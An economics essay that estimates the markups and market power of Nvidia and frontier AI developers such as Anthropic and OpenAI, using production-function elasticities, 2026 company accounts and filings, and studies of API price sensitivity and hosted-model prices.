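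If all firms in a sector have the same technology, an error in the estimated elasticity changes every markup by the same proportion. For example, if the true elasticity is 0.8 and the regression gives 0.6, every estimated markup is a quarter too low. But a firm with twice its rival's markup still appears to have twice its rival's, and a markup that grows by 10% still appears to grow by 10%. This no longer holds if firms use different technologies, or if the technology changes during the period.

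### Nvidia's markup

The method is easier to apply to Nvidia than to a model developer, because Nvidia has published accounts for many years and mostly sells physical goods. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026 and a gross margin of 74.8%. Its cost of goods sold was therefore about $29.2 billion, or 25.2% of revenue. With an elasticity of 0.85,

markup = 0.85 / 0.252 = 3.4

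With an elasticity θ of 0.4, the markup is 1.6, and it is above 1 for any elasticity above 0.252. When the input is the cost of goods sold, α is 1 minus the gross margin, so the gross margin is the only Nvidia data this calculation uses. If θ were 1, the Lerner index would equal the gross margin.

Neither elasticity is estimated from Nvidia's production. The 0.85 is an average for all listed US firms. A sector-level estimate, like those of De Loecker and colleagues, would not help much, because Nvidia's sector also includes carmakers and machinery makers that run their own factories. An elasticity of 0.4 would mean that 10% more spending on manufacturing and components yields only 4% more output.

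Profits provide a check on these numbers. In the Kansas City Fed's *Panel on Changing Market Structure and Implications for Monetary Policy*, Syverson sets out a relationship that must hold if firms minimise cost:

pure profit / revenue = 1 − ν / markup

Here ν is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of every input, and pure profit is what remains after paying for capital. If ν is 1 (constant returns to scale), a markup of 1.6 implies a pure profit of 37% of revenue, or about $43 billion. Nvidia's operating income was $77.5 billion, so the other $35 billion or so would have to be the cost of capital for a single quarter. De Loecker and colleagues charge 12% a year for depreciation and risk, and at that rate Nvidia would need more than $1 trillion of capital. For comparison, it spent $13 billion on research in the first nine months of its previous financial year.

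An elasticity of 0.4 is therefore too low for a period long enough for suppliers to expand. It could be right for a single quarter in which factories are full and more spending buys few extra chips. A markup of 3.4 fits the accounts if Nvidia has modest economies of scale, with ν at about 1.1. With constant returns, the accounts imply a markup of about 3.0 before any charge for capital and somewhat less after it.

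Research spending could also be counted as a cost. In the same quarter of 2025, Nvidia spent $4.7 billion on research, or 81% of its operating expenses. If the proportion was the same a year later, research made up about $7.4 billion of the $9.2 billion in operating expenses.

| Costs included | Cost ($ billions) | Revenue / cost | Markup if θ = 0.85 | Markup if θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 29.2 | 3.97 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
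| Goods sold and research (estimated) | 36.6 | 3.16 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Goods sold and all operating expenses | 38.4 | 3.02 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

Adding research to production costs lowers the estimated markup from 3.4 to 2.7, but the lower figure is not a better estimate. This quarter's research goes mostly into future chips, so it is not part of the cost of making one more chip now. Even if research were an adjustable input, the calculation would be inconsistent, because it raises the input's share of revenue, α, without changing the output elasticity, θ. Manufacturing and research together would have a higher elasticity than manufacturing alone, and using that elasticity would give the same markup as before. Research spending does belong in a calculation of rent.

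Changes in Nvidia's markup are more reliable than its level, provided that the elasticity has stayed about the same. With an elasticity of 0.85, the markup was 3.3 in the quarter to October 2024, 3.2 a year later and 3.4 in October 2026. It hardly moved while quarterly revenue more than tripled, from $35 billion to $116 billion. However, Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. This would lower the markup to about 3.0. The formula does not separate the effect of lower prices from that of more expensive components.

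These figures come from Nvidia's results announcement of 17 November. The full quarterly report was late because the company had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, as Dina reports in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026). Weak controls make errors more likely but do not mean the figures are wrong. An error of one percentage point in the gross margin would change the markup by about 4%, which is small compared with the effect of choosing a different elasticity.

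Nvidia's supply contracts are a more serious problem. The formula assumes that a firm can buy any amount of the input at a given price, and De Loecker and colleagues explicitly rule out long-term contracts that tie the price to the quantity. According to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*, Nvidia's supply commitments have reached $390 billion. That is more than three years of its cost of goods sold at the October rate.

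If Nvidia wants more chips than its suppliers can deliver, an extra chip is worth more to it than the contract price. Its true marginal cost is then higher than its accounting cost, and its true markup is lower than the measured one. For example, if the inputs were worth 50% more than Nvidia pays for them, a measured markup of 3.4 would correspond to a true markup of about 2.3, and the rest would be a return to having secured scarce supplies. If demand fell and Nvidia had more chips than it could sell, the measured markup would be too low.

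### Why the method strains at the model layer

Estimating an elasticity requires data from many firms, and there are very few frontier developers. The regression that Benkard and colleagues reconstruct has five slopes, which De Loecker and colleagues estimate from all the listed firms in a sector over five years. Even if all eight developers that the OECD counted at the frontier in April 2026 had published five years of accounts, there would be only 40 observations, and some of those would be unusable because the regression also needs each firm's figures for the previous year. Most have not published such accounts. Google and Meta do publish accounts, but their models are a small part of their businesses.

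An economist could use an elasticity estimated for a wider sector, as in the Nvidia calculation. For developers, that would be the information sector, which includes telephone companies and publishers. Their costs have little in common with those of running a language model, so the elasticity would be close to a guess. Since the markup is proportional to the elasticity θ, any percentage error in θ would produce the same percentage error in the markup.

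A longer history would not help much, because the technology changes too quickly. Pooling five years of data assumes that the elasticity stays about the same, but five years covers several generations of models. If a developer finds a way to answer requests with half the compute, its α falls, and an elasticity estimated from older models may no longer apply. Such rapid change also weakens De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti's defence of trends, which works for a sector where firms share a stable technology.

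Compute is the natural input to use, since developers use it to produce answers. But they reserve much of it years in advance, as with OpenAI's reported long-term leases and Anthropic's commitments to Google's chips. They cannot shed this compute when demand is weak or quickly get more when demand is strong.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. A developer leases chips for $1 billion a year, whether or not it uses them, and they can serve up to 1 billion units of output. It charges $3 a unit. In the first year it sells 400 million units, and in the second it sells 1 billion. At an elasticity of 0.85, the formula gives

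first year: 0.85 × $1.2 billion / $1 billion = 1.0

second year: 0.85 × $3 billion / $1 billion = 2.6

The true markup moves in the opposite direction. It is very high in the first year, when most of the chips are idle and one more unit costs almost nothing to serve. In the second year it is about 1, because serving one more unit means turning away a customer who would have paid $3.

The problem is smaller for a developer that supplements its reserved chips with chips rented by the hour. Dividing the hourly rent by the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour then gives a direct estimate of the marginal cost of a token, without estimating an elasticity. An outsider can look up the rent but would still have to work out how many tokens the developer gets from a chip in an hour.

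## Reading markups from AI developers' own accounts

A developer's accounts record the total it spends on chips, so using them to measure markups avoids having to estimate the elasticities that the production approach requires. But accountants sort costs into categories that suit investors and tax authorities, and none of those categories is marginal cost.

Anthropic is the best example so far. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. It added third-quarter results on 2 November, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

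### From $41 million to $17 billion

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and was $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Costs grew much more slowly, so revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

The table below combines figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). First-quarter costs are the nine-month totals minus the costs for the second and third quarters. Operating income is revenue minus operating expenses, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

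| 2026 | Revenue ($ billions) | Compute and infrastructure | All operating expenses | Operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.4 | 6.4 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.6 | 10.6 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.9 | 17.5 | −0.57 |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity and on compute it bought at short notice because demand had outrun its reserved capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company as putting this short-term compute at $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's total, and describing it as significantly more expensive than compute under multi-year contracts.

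Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in that quarter. Anthropic did not publish the premium it paid for short-term over long-term compute, but a 50% premium would explain nearly all of the fall. Price cuts and discounts mattered less. Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and adding that back would raise the third-quarter figure only to $1.78.

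### Three ratios of revenue to cost

Dividing second-quarter revenue by cost gives very different results depending on which costs count.

| Costs counted | Cost ($ billions) | Revenue / cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | about 1.7 | 6.7 | Is it worth serving customers with models that already exist? |
| All compute and infrastructure | 5.6 | 2.1 | Does revenue cover the computing for present customers and future models? |
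| All operating expenses | 10.6 | 1.09 | Did the company cover its costs that quarter, research included? |

The ratio of 6.7 rests on a reported inference margin of 85%, since 1 / (1 − 0.85) is 6.7. This margin is less certain than the other figures because reports differ on its source. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* presents it as coming from the filing. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* describes it as a measure used by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, although the article's summary credits the prospectus.

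许 warns that Anthropic's margins are not interchangeable. For instance, SemiAnalysis also gives a "compute margin" of 41%, but subtracting all compute costs from Anthropic's revenue leaves 52% in the second quarter and 45% in the first half. SemiAnalysis must be using a different definition or period. The definition also matters for the 85%, because a margin that leaves out the costs of free users or customer support will be higher than one that includes them.

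One check suggests that the figure is about right for computing costs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That is less than $3.0 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, which implies a margin of at least about 82%.

The other check starts from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% in 2025, when serving customers cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue. According to SemiAnalysis, revenue per megawatt of inference computing has since risen from about $16 million to more than $60 million. If a megawatt costs the same as before, the cost of serving customers has fallen to about 16 cents per dollar of revenue, which implies a margin of 84%. The two checks are not fully independent, since both draw on analysts' readings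 of the same filing.

The 6.7 figure divides revenue by the average cost of inference, not the marginal cost, so it isn't the markup even if the 85% is exact. Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter, so its extra answers probably ran on expensive chips. If those chips cost 50% more than the average, an extra dollar's worth of answers would cost 22.5 cents instead of 15, and the markup would be 4.4. At quiet hours, when chips are idle, the markup could be far above 6.7.

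Changes between quarters give another estimate of marginal cost. Anthropic's compute spending rose by 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue from the first quarter to the second, and by 80 cents from the second to the third. Both figures include extra spending on training, so they overstate the cost of serving the extra customers, but the increase shows that a margin measured in one quarter can be a poor guide to the next.

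The ratio of 2.1 combines the costs of current and future output. If Anthropic had halved its research computing in the second quarter, the ratio would have risen to about 3.2 with no change in prices or the cost of an answer. Anthropic calls the ratio compute efficiency, and Sacra cautions that it does not establish a gross margin. The ratio is most useful for judging whether a developer could keep training at its present rate without new money from investors.

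The ratio of 1.09 is price divided by average cost, so it measures profitability. It is also sensitive to small losses of revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. If the share was 6% in the second quarter and the inference margin was 85%, losing those customers would have removed about $590 million of the $974 million in operating income.

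The highest and lowest ratios are compatible under the relationship Syverson sets out between markup, profit and returns to scale. A markup of 6.7 and a profit of 8% of revenue (ignoring the cost of capital) imply returns to scale, ν, of about 6. This means that 1% more total spending, all of it on inference, would buy about 6% more answers, because training does not have to grow with the number of customers.

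### Three ways to count training

American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development in the period they spend the money, so Anthropic's operating expenses already include training. An economist might instead treat training as an investment and write it off over the months in which the model earns money, or treat it as a recurring cost of staying at the frontier.

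The choice between expensing training costs at once and writing them off over, say, five years matters only because spending is changing. A developer that spends $4 billion on training every year will eventually record $4 billion a year in expenses under either method. When spending grows quickly, writing it off slowly makes current profits look much better.

Anthropic's first quarter of 2026 can serve as an example. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown*, based on reporting by The Information from before the filing, puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion. Suppose all of this went into one generation of models, released for sale on 1 January 2026. At an inference margin of 85%, first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion left a surplus of $4.0 billion. Operating expenses other than compute used about $3.0 billion of that, leaving $1.0 billion before any charge for training.

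| Treatment of training | Charge in the quarter ($ billions) | Operating income ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Expense research compute as Anthropic spends it | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| Write off 2025 training over six months | 2.05 | −1.0 |
| Write off 2025 training over two years | 0.5 | +0.5 |

With an assumed model lifetime of one year, the company breaks even. Whether the quarter shows a loss or a profit therefore depends on the assumed lifetime. The two-year case also slightly overstates profit, because it omits the 2024 training costs that would still be left to write off.

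The evidence favours the shorter lifetime. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This agrees with the OECD's finding that a model is among the best for its price for only a few months. But some of what a company learns in training carries over to later models, so part of the investment outlasts the model itself.

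How long models last also bears on a common defence of loss-making developers, which is that every model is profitable although the company is not. This is arithmetically possible. Suppose that each generation earns m times its training cost in the year after training, net of the cost of serving it, and that the training budget grows by a factor of g each year. If last year's budget was T, then

this year's profit = mT − gT = (m − g) × T

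A model is profitable if m is above 1, and the company loses money if m is below g. The defence is therefore correct when m is between 1 and g. For example, if each model earns twice its cost while the budget triples, the company loses T even though every model is profitable.

In 2025 Anthropic had a surplus of about $1.8 billion over inference costs but spent $4.1 billion on training, so it lost money before paying for anything else. Yet its first-quarter surplus of $4.0 billion nearly covered the 2025 training bill, if that training produced the models on sale. The defence holds for Anthropic when only computing costs are counted.

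The case that each model was profitable is weaker once other costs are included. The $3.0 billion of other expenses in the first quarter included pay for the researchers who build the models, along with sales and administration. If all of it is deducted, the 2025 models would have needed a full year at the first quarter's rate to cover their training costs, and most of Anthropic's revenue had moved to newer models before then. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which would have shortened that time, but some of that revenue came from models trained in 2026. So whether each model was profitable depends largely on how much of the payroll is counted as its cost.

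The markup on an answer should exclude training costs altogether, while the return on one model should spread them over the model's life. Rent is what the company could keep without losing its position, so treating training as a recurring cost seems best for measuring it. Lorica argues that Anthropic could raise its margins for a while by cutting research but would give its competitors an opening. If so, most current training spending is a cost of keeping current customers, and the first line of the table is closer to the truth than the last.

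### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so its operating costs were about $34 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites The Information's later figures for OpenAI, which put first-quarter 2026 revenue at about $5.7 billion and the operating margin at about minus 122%. The 2025 figures for Anthropic in the table below are projections from December of that year and exclude depreciation.

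| Company and period | Revenue ($ billions) | Operating costs ($ billions) | Revenue / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 | 34.0 | 0.38 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 12.7 | 0.45 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 6.4 | 0.74 |

OpenAI could have market power even with a ratio below 1. It might charge paying customers several times what they cost to serve and spend the surplus on training and free users. Anthropic's higher ratio may reflect lower research spending per dollar of sales rather than higher markups. Several accounting choices also make the two companies hard to compare.

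Free users are probably the largest complication. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from subscribers who cost $3 billion to serve, and spends another $3 billion serving free users. Its gross margin is 70% if it books the spending on free users as marketing, and 40% if it books it as cost of goods sold. The 70% figure better reflects the markup that subscribers pay. A measure of profit has to include both costs, and should treat free use partly as an investment if free users later subscribe or attract advertising.

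A developer's ratio of profit to revenue also depends on how it books sales made through cloud companies. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer can report revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 (gross booking) or revenue of $80 (net booking). Which method applies depends on who counts as the seller under the accounting rules. Profit is the same under both methods.

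Suppose that Anthropic books these sales gross and that the clouds keep 20%. Booking them net would then reduce its second-quarter revenue from $11.6 billion to $10.4 billion. The ratio of revenue to inference cost would fall from 6.7 to 6.0, and the ratio to all compute from 2.1 to 1.9, while the ratio to all operating expenses would barely change. Comparing a developer that books gross with one that books net can therefore show a gap in markups where none exists.

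Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Leaving them out raises the second-quarter margin from 8% to 19% and the ratio from 1.09 to 1.23. The adjusted margin for the third quarter was 15%. Share-based pay should count as a cost when measuring rent, because engineers accept shares in place of cash and existing shareholders bear the cost as each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. The donation charge is harder to classify than share-based pay. It is partly a benefit that helps to recruit staff and partly a gift out of the owners' wealth, and a $2 billion charge in one quarter is a poor guide to the cost of supplying AI.

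Payments between related companies can distort costs too. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. If an owner charges more than the market price for compute, some of the developer's profit shows up as the owner's cloud revenue. If it charges less, the developer looks more profitable than it is.

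The largest figures in the accounts are the least relevant to market power. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the net loss. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it has promised are worth more, and it records the increase as a loss.

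Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that investors should ignore the charge because the notes are effectively shares already. Noteholders record the same revaluation as a gain. When investors expect larger profits, they value Anthropic more highly, which increases the charge and lowers net income. OpenAI's 2025 income statement has roughly $40 billion of charges below the operating loss line, which Cape Fear Advisors attribute to the same kind of revaluation. Operating income is therefore a much better starting point than net income for measuring rents at both companies.

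### Accounting profit and economic profit

An old objection would remain even after all these corrections. In *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits* (1983), the economists Franklin Fisher and John McGowan argued that nothing about monopoly can be inferred from accounting returns. Both had worked on IBM's defence against a US antitrust suit in which the government pointed to the company's high profits. An economist's rate of return is the discount rate at which the present value of an investment's future income equals the investment's cost. An accountant divides one year's profit by the book value of the assets. Fisher and McGowan showed that the two rates can differ widely, depending on when the income arrives, how the accountant writes off the assets and how fast the company grows.

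Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model that earns nothing in its first year and $121 million at the end of its second. The true return is 10% a year. If the accountant writes off the cost in two equal parts, the developer reports a loss of $50 million on assets of $100 million in the first year, an accounting return of −50%. In the second year, it reports a profit of $71 million on assets of $50 million, a return of 142%.

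A company that starts one such model every year always has one model in its first year and one in its second. It earns $21 million on assets of $150 million, an accounting return of 14%. If the company doubles its spending every year, this year's new model costs $200 million, and the company writes off half of that, $100 million, this year. The older model still contributes $71 million, so the company loses $29 million on assets of $250 million, a return of −12%. Every model earns 10% in both cases, but the accounting return equals 10% only if spending also grows by 10% a year.

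Anthropic spent more than four times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. When spending grows this fast, an accounting return is almost useless as a measure of what the company's models earn. Expensing training costs immediately makes the problem worse, because the models, which are the company's most valuable asset, then have a book value of zero.

William Long and David Ravenscraft replied in 1984 that Fisher and McGowan had relied on unusual examples, and that accounting profits are informative on average across real companies. Their reply does little to justify relying on frontier developers' accounts, because errors can cancel out in an average over many mature firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, all growing unusually fast.

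Jeremy Edwards, John Kay and Colin Mayer gave a more useful reply in *The Economic Analysis of Accounting Profitability* (1987). They showed that accounts can yield the true return over a run of years if one deducts a charge for capital and values the assets properly at the start and end. In the example, a 10% charge on opening assets turns the first year's loss into −$60 million and the second year's profit into $66 million. Discounted at 10%, these become −$54.5 million and +$54.5 million, which cancel, as they should for an investment that earns exactly its cost of capital. Writing the asset off more quickly would change each year's profit but not the discounted total.

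This method suits AI models better than it suits factories. If most of a model's income arrives within a year of its release, an economist doesn't have to wait decades to add it up. But the assets at the end are hard to value, because research that leads to several later models has no obvious price. The stock market's valuation can't be used instead, because it already includes any monopoly profits that investors expect.

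When spending grows quickly, expensing it understates profit. Anthropic's positive operating income in the second quarter is therefore good evidence that its existing models earned more than they cost, but its losses in the other two quarters are weak evidence that they did not.

Measuring rent also requires deducting a return on capital. By Mowshowitz's tally, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used up about $10 billion. On Sacra's lower estimate of its fundraising, it had used none. A 10% return on $10 billion is $250 million a quarter, which would leave about $0.7 billion of rent in the second quarter. Over the first nine months, rent comes to about −$2 billion after the operating loss and the capital charge, or roughly zero without the donation charge. These estimates make no allowance for the risk Anthropic took on with its long-term compute commitments.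 If training counts as a recurring cost, Anthropic had earned little or no rent by September 2026, even though it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference.

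## Estimating market power from prices and customer demand

Company accounts do not show marginal cost, so economists also estimate markups from how customers respond to prices. The less a firm's customers react to a price rise, the further above marginal cost it can profitably set its price. If the firm already charges its most profitable price, economists can calculate its markup from the strength of that reaction.

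### The elasticity rule

Consider again the model that costs $1 per unit to serve and sells for $3. Suppose the developer sells 100 units. Raising the price by 1%, or 3 cents, would gain it about $3 on the units it still sold and lose it $2 on every unit customers stopped buying. If the price elasticity is 1.5, customers would buy 1.5 fewer units, so the loss would also be $3. A small price cut would gain nothing either, so $3 is the most profitable price.

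The same reasoning works for any price P, marginal cost MC, quantity Q and elasticity ε. A small price rise ΔP brings in Q × ΔP and loses (P − MC) × ΔQ, where ΔQ is the number of units lost. At the most profitable price the two are equal, which gives

L = (P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

markup = ε / (ε − 1)

An elasticity of 5 implies a markup of 1.25, and an elasticity of 2 implies a markup of 2. As the elasticity falls towards 1, the implied markup grows without limit. Below 1 the rule has no solution, because a higher price would raise revenue and leave fewer units to supply. A profit-maximizing firm would therefore keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive.

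### Developers with several models

Most developers sell a range of models, and a customer who gives up one may move to another from the same developer. The diversion ratio D is the share of model A's lost sales that go to model B. If one developer owns both, a lost sale of A costs it the surplus on A minus D times the surplus on B. The rule for A becomes

L_A = 1 / ε_A + D × (P_B − MC_B) / P_A

Suppose model A costs $1 a unit to serve and has a demand elasticity of 2. A developer with no other model would charge $2. If half of A's lost sales go to a sister model that earns $1 of profit a unit, the most profitable price for A is $3, even though A's customers are as sensitive to price as before. An economist who ignored the sister model would infer that A's price is twice its cost, when it is three times its cost. Antitrust agencies use diversion ratios in the same way to predict the effects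 of mergers, since a merger turns a rival's product into a sister product.

The extra term is smaller when the sister model is cheap. OpenAI's late-2026 price list, *Flagship models*, shows GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices, $2 and $10. If half of Astra's lost sales went to Sol, and Sol had a Lerner index of 0.8, the extra term would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.1. An elasticity of 2 for Astra would then imply a markup of 2.5 instead of 2.

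### How business customers choose

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines two sources of data on business customers. The OpenRouter data cover prices since July 2023 and token use since January 2025. The data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, record each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. The Azure records cover mainly OpenAI's models, so they would not show that a firm also used Claude through Amazon.

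The paper compares the prices of 152 models, adjusting for their scores on an index of benchmarks. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score (the abstract rounds this to 90%). Yet open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to only 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Either the scores miss something customers value, or customers avoid open models because they worry about privacy, support or reputation.

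Willingness to pay also varies by task. In late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. Few customers bought the best model available. The top model scored above 0.7 on one index, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less.

The leading models changed quickly. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of tokens that month, up from 20% to 30% three or four months earlier, and none of them existed in February. The leading developer also changed. Anthropic peaked at 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August.

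Turnover among models overstates the competitive threat to developers, because many models are replaced by newer ones from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model grew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, seems to have added to total use without taking much from any other model. A workshop summary, MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, makes the general claim that new models rarely draw demand from other developers' customers.

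These case studies show where a new model's users came from, so they are imperfect evidence of high diversion within Anthropic's range. The elasticity rule depends on where users would go if their current model became more expensive, and some who would gladly take a free upgrade from Anthropic might respond to a price increase by switching to Google.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) directly estimated how usage responds to prices. Lisk sorted 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier, and followed them for 27 weeks from August 2025. A 1% price rise for one product increased use of another by 0.126% on average if both were open or both were closed, and by 0.008% if one was open and the other closed. For two products of equal size, roughly 16% of the tokens one lost by raising its price would go to the other if they were in the same group,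 and 1% if they were not.

If that is right, cheap open models put less pressure on closed developers than their prices suggest. But Lisk's method assumes that customers who stay within a group divide among its models in proportion to market share, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's customers prefer another Anthropic model to one of OpenAI's. The rule for several models requires that information.

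Customers who use several suppliers at once, or multi-home, should be more sensitive to price because they have already tested an alternative. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. However, most of these firms sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) had found multi-homing common among the apps on OpenRouter, which attracts customers who want a choice.

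A firm may send 90% of its usage to one model because it thinks that model is the best for the price, and keep a second as a fallback, so the 90% share does not show that the firm is stuck with the first model. The Azure figures count models rather than developers, so a firm that used two OpenAI models counts as multi-homing even though it depends on one supplier.

The version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 uses only OpenRouter's data. Its abstract repeats the findings on the price gap, turnover and differences between uses, but not those on multi-homing or elasticities. Those two findings come from the 2025 working paper, which describes its elasticities as preliminary.

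### Why an elasticity of 1.1 does not mean a markup of 11

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticities to find out whether customers would spend more in total if tokens were cheaper. They did not calculate markups. Their estimates use 32,539 daily observations of hosts, the companies that run open-weight models and sell access to them. The last column below applies the elasticity rule.

| Comparison | Elasticity | Implied markup |
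|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | No solution |
| Hosts of the same model, allowing for the date | 1.08 | 13.5 |
| Hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for each host's usual share | 1.11 | 10.1 |

The first estimate is too low because, like Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.7, it compares models of different quality. The third is the paper's preferred estimate. Rounding it to 1.1 changes the implied markup to 11, but the statistical margin of error matters far more. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the implied markup could be anything from 2.9 upwards.

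The estimate covers only open-weight models, because companies that sell the same closed model nearly always charge the same price for it. A markup of 11 would therefore apply to the companies hosting open-weight models, not to developers like OpenAI. Hosts are very unlikely to have such markups, because any rival with the hardware could download the same model, halve the price and still charge more than five times its cost.

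The 1.11 figure also cannot simply be applied to closed models. Customers should switch more readily between two hosts of one model than between two different models, so a developer's elasticity should be lower than a host's. If 1.11 were right for hosts, the elasticity for developers could easily be below 1, where the rule has no solution.

One likely reason for the low estimate is that it captures only the first few days of customers' reactions. A company may take weeks to notice a price change, test another host and move its software. If the elasticity is 1.1 within days but 3 within six months, a firm that plans to keep its price for six months should set it using an elasticity close to 3, which implies a price about 1.5 times marginal cost.

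Prices can also respond to demand. A host that suddenly wins customers may raise its price because its chips are full, so price and use rise together and customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. Comparing hosts of the same model on the same day removes changes in demand for the model, but not changes in demand for one host. OpenRouter's software can make customers seem more sensitive to price than they are. When customers let it choose the host, it favours cheap ones, and the data record its choices as customers' reactions to price.

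Closed models are even harder to study because their prices seldom change. In Lisk's data, changes in a model's own price account for only 0.02% of all price variation, so Lisk grouped models into products. A product's average price can then change just because customers move between the models in it. Lisk's main elasticity estimate, 0.78, assumes that OpenRouter's customers could have bought twice as many tokens as they did. Assuming one and a half times as many gives 1.10, and assuming three times as many gives an impossible result, in which higher prices increase demand.

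Lisk suggests that developers may charge less than the price that would maximize profit today, to attract customers who will find it costly to leave later. If so, the rule's central assumption fails and the rule overstates the markup. Anthropic's inference margin of about 85% would match an elasticity of 1.18 if its marginal cost equaled its average inference cost, so an elasticity just above 1 is not absurd for a developer. But raising the elasticity from 1.11 to 1.18 lowers the markup from 10 to 6.7, and no existing study can measure elasticities that precisely.

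### Hosted models as a measure of cost

Another method uses prices to estimate marginal cost. Hosts of an open-weight model have not paid to train it, and they compete to sell the same thing, so the lowest price among them should be close to the cost of running the model, including hardware. In MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), Aaron Scher applied this method to nine models with an average of 8.7 hosts each, using prices from around the start of 2025.

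The lowest price depended closely on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A line fitted to the data put the cost per million tokens at

$0.03 + $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters

Scher then used the method on the original GPT-4, which OpenAI priced at $37.50 per million tokens in 2023. Rumours about its design suggested that it cost as much to run as a conventional model with 950 billion parameters. Based on the line for the cheapest hosts, OpenAI's price was about 18 times marginal cost. It was 4.5 times marginal cost based on a line fitted to Together AI's prices, and twice marginal cost based on one fitted to Azure's. Scher concluded that the markup was probably between 1 and 10.

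The range is so wide because hosts charge very different prices for the same model. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the cheapest host charged $0.20 per million tokens, the median about $0.70 and the most expensive $2.90. The cheapest may have been selling at a loss to gain customers, or running a compressed version of the model. Some of the others may have charged more because they offered faster service or sold to corporate customers who never compared prices.

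Taken literally, this method contradicts the elasticity estimate, because it assumes that hosts charge almost no markup, while the elasticity rule implies a markup of about 10. The hosted price is the more believable guide for the cheapest hosts, which compete almost entirely on price. A host that keeps its customers while charging several times the lowest price may well have some market power.

Applying the method to current models would require new host prices and a guess at the models' sizes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $16 per million tokens if customers send three input tokens for every output token. On Scher's line, that price would cover the cost of hosting a conventional model with about 8 trillion parameters. Hosting has become cheaper since early 2025, so the same price would now cover a larger model.

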